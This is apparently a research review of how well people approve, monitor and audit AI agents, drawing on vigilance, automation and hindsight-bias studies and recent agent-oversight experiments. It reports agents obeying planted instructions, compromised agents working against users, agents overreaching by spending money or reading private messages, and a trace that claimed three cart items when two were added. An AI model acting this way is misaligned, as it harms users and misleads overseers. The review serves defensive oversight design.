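*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious fixes for the low-prevalence effect that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at. A second reader helped in one study but not in another. The failure of enforced waiting suggests that greying out an "approve" button for five seconds may not make people read what they are approving.

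Planting known bad cases works better. Many countries require it in airport screening, where software inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker and colleagues tested the idea by asking 102 students to search displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in one display in ten. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with known Ts into the 250 real ones and gave feedback on the extras, students found more of the real Ts, with no significant rise in false alarms.

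A further experiment asked 160 people to search for two targets, T and O. When every planted case was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because participants looked first at items resembling the target researchers had planted most often. Detection in that experiment rose from 68% to about 76%, although participants inspected no more items than before. So if the office plants only emails with raw invoice rows attached, it should not expect the employee to get better at noticing a payment to the wrong account.

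Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because the operator would stop trusting the system. Telling people afterwards which cases were tests should reduce that problem but may not remove it, because Becker and colleagues concluded that planted cases work by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone. Someone who believes bad emails are common may well hold up more good ones. An earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

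Planted cases are therefore a reasonable choice for a company that cannot afford a second reviewer but can already name the failures it is worried about. They also measure the employee's hit rate, which she and her manager would otherwise have to guess.

### Reliable automation and competing tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how well people monitor automation while doing other tasks. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the gauges for faults. Sometimes the automation failed to deal with a fault, and the volunteers had to detect the failure. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of the failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation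 varied.

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected automation failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment depended mostly on where people put their attention.

The short sessions and frequent failures probably explain why this result differs from Mackworth's, whose participants also had nothing to do but watch. Each session lasted only 30 minutes, and failures came every few minutes, far more often than any office would tolerate from an agent it kept in use. The result therefore does not show that people can watch a very reliable system all day if nobody interrupts them.

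In the experiment, complacency disappeared when the researchers removed the competing tasks, which supports giving the run-time overseer protected time. An employee who answers prompts between her own emails is in the situation that produced complacency, and training her is unlikely to make up for it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias either.

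### Imperfect alerts

Bainbridge's answer to poor human monitoring was an alarm, but she then asked who would notice if the alarm was not working properly. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled studies comparing people who used imperfect diagnostic aids with people who had none. They estimated that an aid improved performance only if its reliability was above about 70%, and that below this level people did worse with the aid than without it.

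Designers should not use 70% as a target for an AI monitor. Reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, so a detector that judges 99% of the invoice agent's actions correctly would still raise about 20 false alerts a day and only two true ones. The employee would learn within a week that most alerts are false.

The synthesis supports setting alert thresholds by their effect on the person and the detector together. It did not test a particular threshold, and it gives no figure for how many false alerts someone will tolerate before she starts dismissing them unread. Bainbridge suggested adding some analysis of the alarms, because a "proliferation of flashing red lights" confuses operators. For the invoice agent, that could mean grouping the twenty-two alerts by supplier, so that the employee can dismiss a batch at once if its alerts share a harmless cause. None of these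 experiments tested this approach.

### Taking over after passive watching

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system that did more of the work for some participants than for others. When the system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Participants under full automation had usually perceived the relevant information, but they understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

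This is the main evidence for giving overseers active tasks, an approach other researchers have tested. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets in a flight task. When pilots kept the final decision to release a weapon, they responded faster on a separate monitoring task than they did under full automation.

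However, an active task has to make the person use the information. Bainbridge describes the traditional practice of making operators log readings, and remarks that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The employee could easily click "approve" 2,000 times without noticing what she was approving. A better task might be asking her to pick the file's source from a short list before she sees the agent's account of it, although none of these studies tried anything like that.

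Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered worse from automation failures if the machine had been carrying out the actions for them. But letting the machine choose between options was associated with higher situation awareness. So people who hand over more work do not always understand less, and it matters which part they hand over.

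Situation awareness includes anticipating what comes next, so designers often propose displaying the automation's projected future state, such as the agent's next three steps. None of the experiments above tested such a display. Bainbridge doubted a similar idea, a display of the values that the process should currently have. She argued that an operator won't look at it if the computer hardly ever fails.

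Far more data on take-overs come from studies of car drivers. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of automated driving and found an average take-over time of a little under three seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only on a screen, and when they had already been through a take-over in the experiment. They were slower with a phone or other device in their hands. These results support audible alerts and regular drills for overseers. Overseers of agents may need longer than three seconds, though, because most have to understand the situation before they act, while a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the road. On attention before a take-over, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings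 about how partial automation affects drivers' workload and glances away from the road.

### More automation, harder falls?

The most influential summary of this research is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and they defend the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

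The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The average correlation between degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine conditions and −0.34 when people had to resume the task after a breakdown. The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned both kinds of automation, the average correlation was +0.68 in routine conditions and −0.90 after a breakdown.

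The −0.90 looks alarming for AI agents, which are well past that line, but only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The pooled result is good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Crews ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. With more support, they were no worse at handling a valve that failed to close, and one measure of their situation awareness improved.

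Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed while the computer support was still working, so the study had not tested what happens when automation itself fails. They also objected that awareness was measured by asking which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' ratings of how out of the loop they felt did follow the lumberjack pattern.

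The objection about the valve seems right, and it matters for AI oversight because when an agent follows planted instructions, the agent that fails is the one that was doing the work. Still, Wickens and colleagues concede that it is an open question whether the effect applies to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that experiments on simple tasks therefore cannot predict how people will perform in complex systems.

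### From gauges to text and code

The participants in these experiments watched dials, simulators and pictures, whereas the employee in the invoice office reads text, and someone overseeing a coding agent reads much more of it. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents in office work. It is easy to see how the argument applies, but the post includes no measurements.

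How well the results transfer depends partly on whether the control is a gate or a switch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments soon vanish, while a screening image stays until the reader moves on. A gate such as an approval prompt also waits, so the studies of rare targets are a better guide to it. A switch such as the sixty-second stop button is closer to vigilance experiments like Mackworth's clock. Rarity still matters when events keep coming. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed the rarer of two targets more often and took longer to find it.

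The pace also differs. *Vigilance and Target Detection* gives five events a minute as an example of a slow rate and thirty as a faster one, and performance declines more steeply over time at fast rates. The employee gets about four prompts a minute, so her performance may decline less steeply than the classical curves suggest, although each prompt takes much more thought than noticing a pointer jump. The evidence on complexity is conflicting. In one experiment, people watching three displays began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watched between six and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but missed many signals throughout.

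A larger gap is that participants nearly always knew what they were looking for, such as a letter T. The employee doesn't know in advance what a harmful email will look like, and a code reviewer may face a fault that nobody has seen before. The employee could easily miss a larger share of problems than participants did in the laboratory, and planted cases would help her least with the failures she most needs help with, those that nobody thought to plant.

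Take-over research applies to some agents better than to others. Bainbridge separated processes that operators can shut down simply and cheaply from those, like an aircraft in flight, that they have to stabilise. Refusing an email is a simple shutdown that takes no special skill. Someone who stops a coding agent halfway through moving a customer database has to work out which records it has already moved, which programs now expect the new format, and whether it is safer to finish or go back. She has to take over like Bainbridge's plant operator, but without the half hour in the control room to learn what the process is doing.

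## Experiments with people who approve or watch AI agents

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which people oversee AI agents rather than dials or baggage scans. People usually let through a large share of the bad actions. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), for example, 48.0% of participants preferred an agent's reply to one that leaked less private information, or rated the two equally good. Accepting the replies they preferred would have raised leakage from 15.7% to between 38.4% and 55.0%, based on how participants later rated which details were harmful to reveal. More recent experiments also vary what people see, so they can help with design.

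### Four approval prompts

The invoice agent comes from an experiment in which Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed in email, cloud documents and procurement. Each person made twelve decisions, six about harmful proposals and six about harmless ones. Twenty people used each of four interfaces.

The conventional prompt briefly described the next action. The second version added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log of events. The fourth rearranged the facts in the log. It quoted the user's restriction at the top, set out the pending action beside the file's history, and put a statement of the combined consequences just above the buttons. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice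 rows and that sending it would transfer it to the approved recipient. It left out whether sending the attachment would break the restriction, so reviewers had to judge that themselves. They could check the statement by opening the events behind it.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time | Comprehension | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
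| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% | 44.3 |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% | 43.0 |

Reviewers who saw the conventional prompt approved more than half of the harmful requests. About three quarters of the improvement from the top row to the bottom row came from giving reviewers more facts, and the rest came from rearranging those facts.

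People with the richer displays also approved fewer harmless requests, so they were partly just refusing more of everything. But they also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the pooled rates, rose from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.8 with the consequence statement.

### The same facts in a different order

The group shown the log and the group shown the consequence statement had the same facts, so comparing them is the most relevant test of whether run-time overseers and auditors need separate designs. A chronological log is roughly what an auditor works from. If people making live decisions do just as well with it, a company could give the employee the auditor's view and avoid paying for a second design.

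Participants approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence statement. After adjustment for task type, task length and trial order, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. That interval includes zero, so the experiment does not establish that the statement prevents more harmful approvals than the log does. The intervals for comprehension and for harmless approvals also include zero.

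The evidence on speed is a little firmer. Decisions were about 5.4 seconds faster with the statement (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds), although this applies only to the fixed set of scenarios that Hossain and colleagues used. An auditor's record is slow to use in a live decision because the reader has to find the two or three relevant events and connect them while the agent waits.

At these speeds, nobody could approve all 2,000 of the invoice agent's daily actions, which would take about 21 hours with the log, 18 with the statement and 9 with the conventional prompt. If the office prompts the employee only for the 100 actions that send data outside the company, she needs 64 minutes a day with the log and 55 with the statement. The possible reduction in harmful approvals is a much stronger reason to build a second interface than the nine minutes saved each day. At the raw rates, two harmful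 actions a day would mean about one fewer leak every six working days.

The statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases and that reviewers may need a diagram of where the file came from. The fourth interface also differed from the log in several ways, so any advantage it has may come as much from the highlighted events as from the sentence above the buttons.

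All the consequence statements in the experiment were correct, but in an office, software would have to write them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this and tested it separately. It caught 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. That false-alert rate would mean about 83 false alerts a day in the invoice office. When the monitor blocked actions by itself, one agent caused harmful effects in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104.

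Those figures are better than any of the human groups managed, though on different cases. They support the proposal by Hossain and colleagues to let software block what it can identify and send people the cases where the record is incomplete. Hossain and colleagues also say that the next study should test whether people notice when consequence statements are wrong. Speed alone would be a poor reason to adopt consequence statements, since *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a display can help people find errors faster while giving them false confidence.

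### Rules written in advance

People can also avoid constant prompts by setting rules before the agent starts, which Baum and Laux would class as anticipatory oversight. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two kinds of live approval.

The analysis covered 113 people, none of whom worked in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

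One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Method | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | Total time |
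|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 s |
| Model screens first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with a screening model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules is included.

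The rules blocked so little mainly because 114 of the 140 were "ask". An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and participants usually said yes when the prompt came. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, a participant had approved 133. Even for private information, where every action in the script was overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never".

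The 66.8% approval rate leaves out actions for which people had chosen "never", because they did not get prompts for those, but this cannot account for the whole difference. If every action that a rule allowed or blocked automatically had instead gone to a prompt and been refused, the group would still have approved 133 of 245 cases, or 54%. Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already done the careful part, but that is a guess that the experiment can't test. Yan added 19 people to this group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

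Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, and 88% of the people asked to approve each action allowed it. Without that action, the approval rates for overreach are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern does not depend on it.

These results complicate the case for better displays. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, so participants were not overlooking a hidden origin, as they had with report.csv. Many seem to have thought that a lounge pass or travel insurance was a reasonable idea, and a clearer history of the file would not change that.

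Fewer prompts did not make people stricter either. With the screening model, seven out of ten prompts were for overreach, compared with seven out of eighteen when people were asked to approve everything, but people did not block more of the overreach. An office that cuts the employee's prompts from 2,000 to 100 shouldn't assume that she will be stricter about those 100. It also can't rely on asking her whether she feels in control, because participants in all three groups reported high control.

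### When to interrupt

In a long task, designers also have to decide when the agent should ask the user to check its work. Checking every step is tedious, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places the checks to minimise total time.

The researchers began by watching eight people use agents. When a result looked wrong, participants went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers' model estimates the time for each of these activities and the chance that each step goes wrong. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next checkpoint from any position.

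Their shopping task has eight steps of 20 seconds each. The agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, so it completes the whole task correctly only 34% of the time (0.875⁸). If step two is wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. With a check after step four, it redoes three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake comes at step seven, the check after step four saves no time, and the person has still spent time on it.

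Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule against a single check at the end, with 48 people and a simulated agent. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. As expected, it saved the most time, about 29%, when the error came early. It saved 2% when the error came in the middle and took 4.5% longer when the error came late.

Each check was also 38% shorter, because people had to consider only the steps since the previous check. Considering only those steps is fine when the mistake is a wrong item in a shopping cart, but it is dangerous for report.csv, because the agent may have copied the raw rows before the previous check.

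The model also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check, and it treats everything before a successful check as correct. If the employee approved the step in which the agent copied the raw rows, the schedule would never send her back to it. The model counts only time, so it treats a leaked email as a few steps to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Their schedule is a good way to save time on work that people can redo, but it should not determine when someone checks an irreversible action.

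### Watching an agent work

Some agents operate websites by clicking and typing while a person watches the screen and steps in if something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this kind of oversight on websites with manipulative designs, such as consent boxes that were already ticked. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an agent made by OpenAI. While overseeing, they watched a recording of the agent, which they could pause. They could approve its actions by letting the recording run or object by skipping the task.

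People avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time when overseeing the agent, compared with 33% when working alone. They avoided trick questions 82% of the time with the agent and 45% alone. Of the sixteen designs, people avoided ten more often with the agent, four equally often and two less often. Each percentage is based on roughly eleven people, so one person can change it by about nine points.

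This is weaker evidence for human oversight than it looks. Tang and colleagues compared overseers with people working alone, and chose Operator because it was the best of six agents at avoiding manipulation, so some of the benefit may have come from the agent. Participants also often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, like skipping the terms and conditions, and not because they had spotted the manipulation. Every task contained a manipulative design, so someone who stopped whenever anything seemed slightly odd would have scored well.

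What the overseers missed is more useful for designing a display. They concentrated on the agent's path and noticed slightly fewer manipulations than when they worked alone. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones". Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and sometimes missing an action while they switched. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A display could list the main alternatives the agent rejected, with a short reason, although Tang and colleagues did not test such a display.

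*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied people whose agents an attacker had compromised. Each of the 303 participants did three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and the agent worked against them in every task. Among people who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% later said that they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual. The share was 20.0% among those who saw a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and 25.0% among those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious. The study found that 2.7% of participants correctly identified the attack.

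The order of the three warnings is believable, but the exact percentages are hard to rely on. The paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Either way, no more than about 54 people noticed something, yet a table comparing their attitudes counts 85. The experiment also had no tasks with an honest agent, so we don't know how many people would have called an honest agent's behavior unusual too.

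Most people who were interrupted by an alert still said afterwards that they had noticed nothing odd. The alert helped far more where people could easily check the output. In a web search task, the share who noticed something odd rose from 9.8% with the initial warning to 50% with the alert, but in an email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. An alert on the employee's screen therefore needs the evidence next to it. Otherwise she may well dismiss it and carry on, and perhaps trust the agent more than before, since some participants who missed an attack took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system.

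### Checks that miss the fault

People can also review an agent's work carefully and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that the automatic checks caught in two, and made a silent mistake that the checks missed in the other two. Participants acted as run-time overseers because they reviewed the code before handing it over.

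Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Laziness does not explain this, because participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases the extra step was generic, like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, and in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

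In one task, the agent added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund exposes the fault, because the answer should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might never expose it. A display listing the requirements that the automatic checks had not covered might have prompted the right test. Dissanayake and colleagues propose such a display but have not tried it.

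If auditors review the overseers as well as the agent, a log of tests run and questions asked would make most of these reviews look diligent. Time spent was a better sign of whether participants had fixed the silent mistake. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably reading or thinking. Heart rate did not distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

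A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this evidence is tentative. If the pattern holds up, planted test cases would have to appear often to keep people alert, as they did in Becker and colleagues' experiment.

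### How far the numbers carry over

Bad cases made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and seven of the eighteen actions in Yan's. In Zhou and colleagues' study, six of each person's seven trials contained an error. Overseers would probably do worse in real work, because bad cases are rare there.

People given the consequence statement refused 14.2% of harmless requests. In the invoice office, that would mean about 283 wrong refusals a day. The employee's manager would soon object, so the rates could not last there.

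The lack of real stakes may have the opposite effect. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. Someone handling her own employer's invoices might read more carefully than an unpaid volunteer with an invented scenario. But she also wants the invoices finished and has other work to do, which could make her less careful. Only data from deployed systems can settle which effect is larger.

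Differences between interfaces are safer to rely on than the absolute rates, because the groups in each experiment faced the same artificial conditions. But sessions lasted about 20 minutes in Hossain and colleagues' study and 11 minutes in Yan's, which is too short for anyone to get used to a prompt. An employee who sees a consequence statement a hundred times a day for six months may stop reading it. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

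A company could test this by planting harmful requests in ordinary work and giving some reviewers the log and others the consequence statement. If the true rates are the 32.5% and 24.2% seen in the experiment, it would need about 460 planted requests per interface for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with the 120 that Hossain and colleagues had. With one planted request per reviewer per day, that means 23 reviewers on each interface for a month, and somewhat more in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

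## Experiments with people who review behaviour after the fact

The auditor in the invoice office has no sixty-second deadline and can read a trace as slowly as he likes. He also often knows how the run ended, which the employee couldn't have known when she answered the prompt. Knowing the outcome helps him find causes, but psychologists have found since the 1970s that it makes people worse at judging whether somebody else should have foreseen a failure.

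### Knowing the outcome

In the classic 1975 experiments reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, reprinted 2003), students in Israel read 150-word accounts of obscure events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence stating that one of the four outcomes had happened, which was false for most of these students.

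Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while students who had read that the British won gave them 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, people who thought an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If a neutral reader of the supplier's note would have put the risk of a leak at 10%, doubling the odds would raise that estimate to 18%. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, as most leaks would.

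Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, and their estimates shifted by 8.7 points. An auditor who asks whether the employee should have refused an email also has to set aside what he knows about the outcome.

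Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One detail in the account was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.8 out of 7, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. An auditor makes a similar judgement when he highlights the important lines of a trace. If he knows about the leak, he will highlight the supplier's note, and anyone who reads his version will wonder how the employee could have missed it.

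Learning from an outcome can still be right. Fischhoff points out that a judge who has seen several similar wars may properly raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory after hearing of another one. An auditor who finds that the agent obeyed a planted note now has good reason to expect it to do so again, but would be wrong to assume that the employee had the same reason when the prompt appeared.

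Attempts to repeat the 1975 results have had mixed success. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect size of 0.60. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12.

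FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, also lists a failed replication from 2024, but that study also looked at depressive symptoms and reported almost the same result as Seda and colleagues, so the two may well share their data. Hindsight bias is probably real, since other researchers have found it in many settings outside these stories, but nobody can say how large it would be in an audit of an AI agent.

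### Good decisions with bad results

Hindsight bias distorts a reviewer's estimate of the risk, but outcome bias affects reviewers even when they know exactly what the risk was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died.

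The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. One man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his thinking at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also gave lower ratings to a man who took the certain $200 if they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

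That last result matters for false alarms because an auditor with this bias will think less of the employee's decision to refuse an email that turns out to be harmless, however suspicious it looked at the time. Nearly all the emails she flags are harmless, so his feedback would steadily teach her to refuse fewer of them.

Baron and Hershey asked eight students from the first experiment whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Those seven showed the bias anyway, including four who thought they had ignored the outcome.

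The first experiment was very small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people and found large effect sizes: 1.10 when a physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Each person saw only one outcome, as an auditor would. In the first experiment, students saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

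Only 44 of these participants said that the outcome should not count, and they still showed the bias. Most of the others thought that it should count. Some auditors may therefore disagree with training that teaches them to disregard outcomes. However, the large effects come from a single medical story, and *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce a related effect on people's judgements of how ethical a decision was.

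It is sometimes reasonable to consider the outcome when judging a decision. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision-maker overlooked something. Baron and Hershey discuss earlier research in which nurses read about a colleague who left a bed rail down. The nurses held the colleague more responsible if the patient fell out of bed, but the fall may have been evidence of how alert the patient was.

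This is another reason for the auditor to see each prompt exactly as the employee saw it. Otherwise he would be partly right to hold the leak against her.

Outcome bias can also affect what people change afterwards. Aiyer and colleagues cite research finding that basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. An auditor who rewrites the agent's rules after a single leak may be making the same mistake.

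### Warnings, alternative explanations and hidden outcomes

Fischhoff's later review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias, the simplest remedy, has no discernible effect. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people decided whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Of those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, compared with 56% of those who were also instructed to avoid hindsight bias.

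Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*. They asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of reoffending. The novices showed hindsight bias, and making them aware of it helped. The professionals showed no significant bias, but the researchers split each sample across three conditions, leaving about 17 people in each, which is too few to show that professionals are immune. A warning is easy to add, so an organisation may as well include one, but it shouldn't rely on it.

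Changing what reviewers think about seems more promising than warning them. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which outcome bias fell when people considered the decision-makers' intentions before judging them. Fischhoff's review suggests that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might reduce hindsight bias.

Fischhoff suggested in 1975 that hindsight bias arises because people who know an outcome reason backwards from it and overlook the other ways things could have gone. Requiring alternative explanations follows from this account. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that the bias shrank when people had to explain how the opposite result could have come about. The matrix of competing hypotheses that Pirolli tested is a more elaborate version of the same idea, and it also reduced distortion without removing it.

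The surest remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. An audit tool could show the trace only up to the approval prompt, ask the auditor whether he would have approved the email, and then reveal the rest. The tool would also have to include runs that ended well, because otherwise the auditor could guess that a run had ended badly from being shown its trace.

The good runs would also show the auditor how often a supposed warning sign appears when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an oddly worded supplier's note appeared in nine of the month's ten bad runs, but also in 300 of the 1,990 good ones. Then only 9 of 309 odd notes, or 3%, came before a leak. An auditor who read only the ten bad runs would conclude that the employee had ignored an obvious signal.

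Hiding the outcome suits some audit tasks better than others. The auditor has to know that the agent leaked the rows before he can investigate why, but he can first judge the employee's decision without knowing the outcome. Operator displays don't need this feature, because nobody knows the outcome yet when the prompt appears. This is one of the clearer reasons to build a separate audit tool, although none of these experiments tested the feature on an AI agent's traces.

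### Checking an agent that works in the background

Hiding the outcome makes auditors fairer, but it doesn't help them find a fault that nobody has noticed. The closest tests of that task are the three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran with employees of a large technology company. The agent worked through Magentic-UI, an interface that lets a person supervise an AI as it uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace includes the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots.

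In the first study, 12 people ran three tasks at once. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser, and approve some of its actions.

Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten and the aquarium sum in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer.

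The pizza error is the most worrying for auditors. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. An auditor who reads only the agent's own account will miss this kind of error, so a log should also include independent evidence, such as screenshots or the shop's confirmation.

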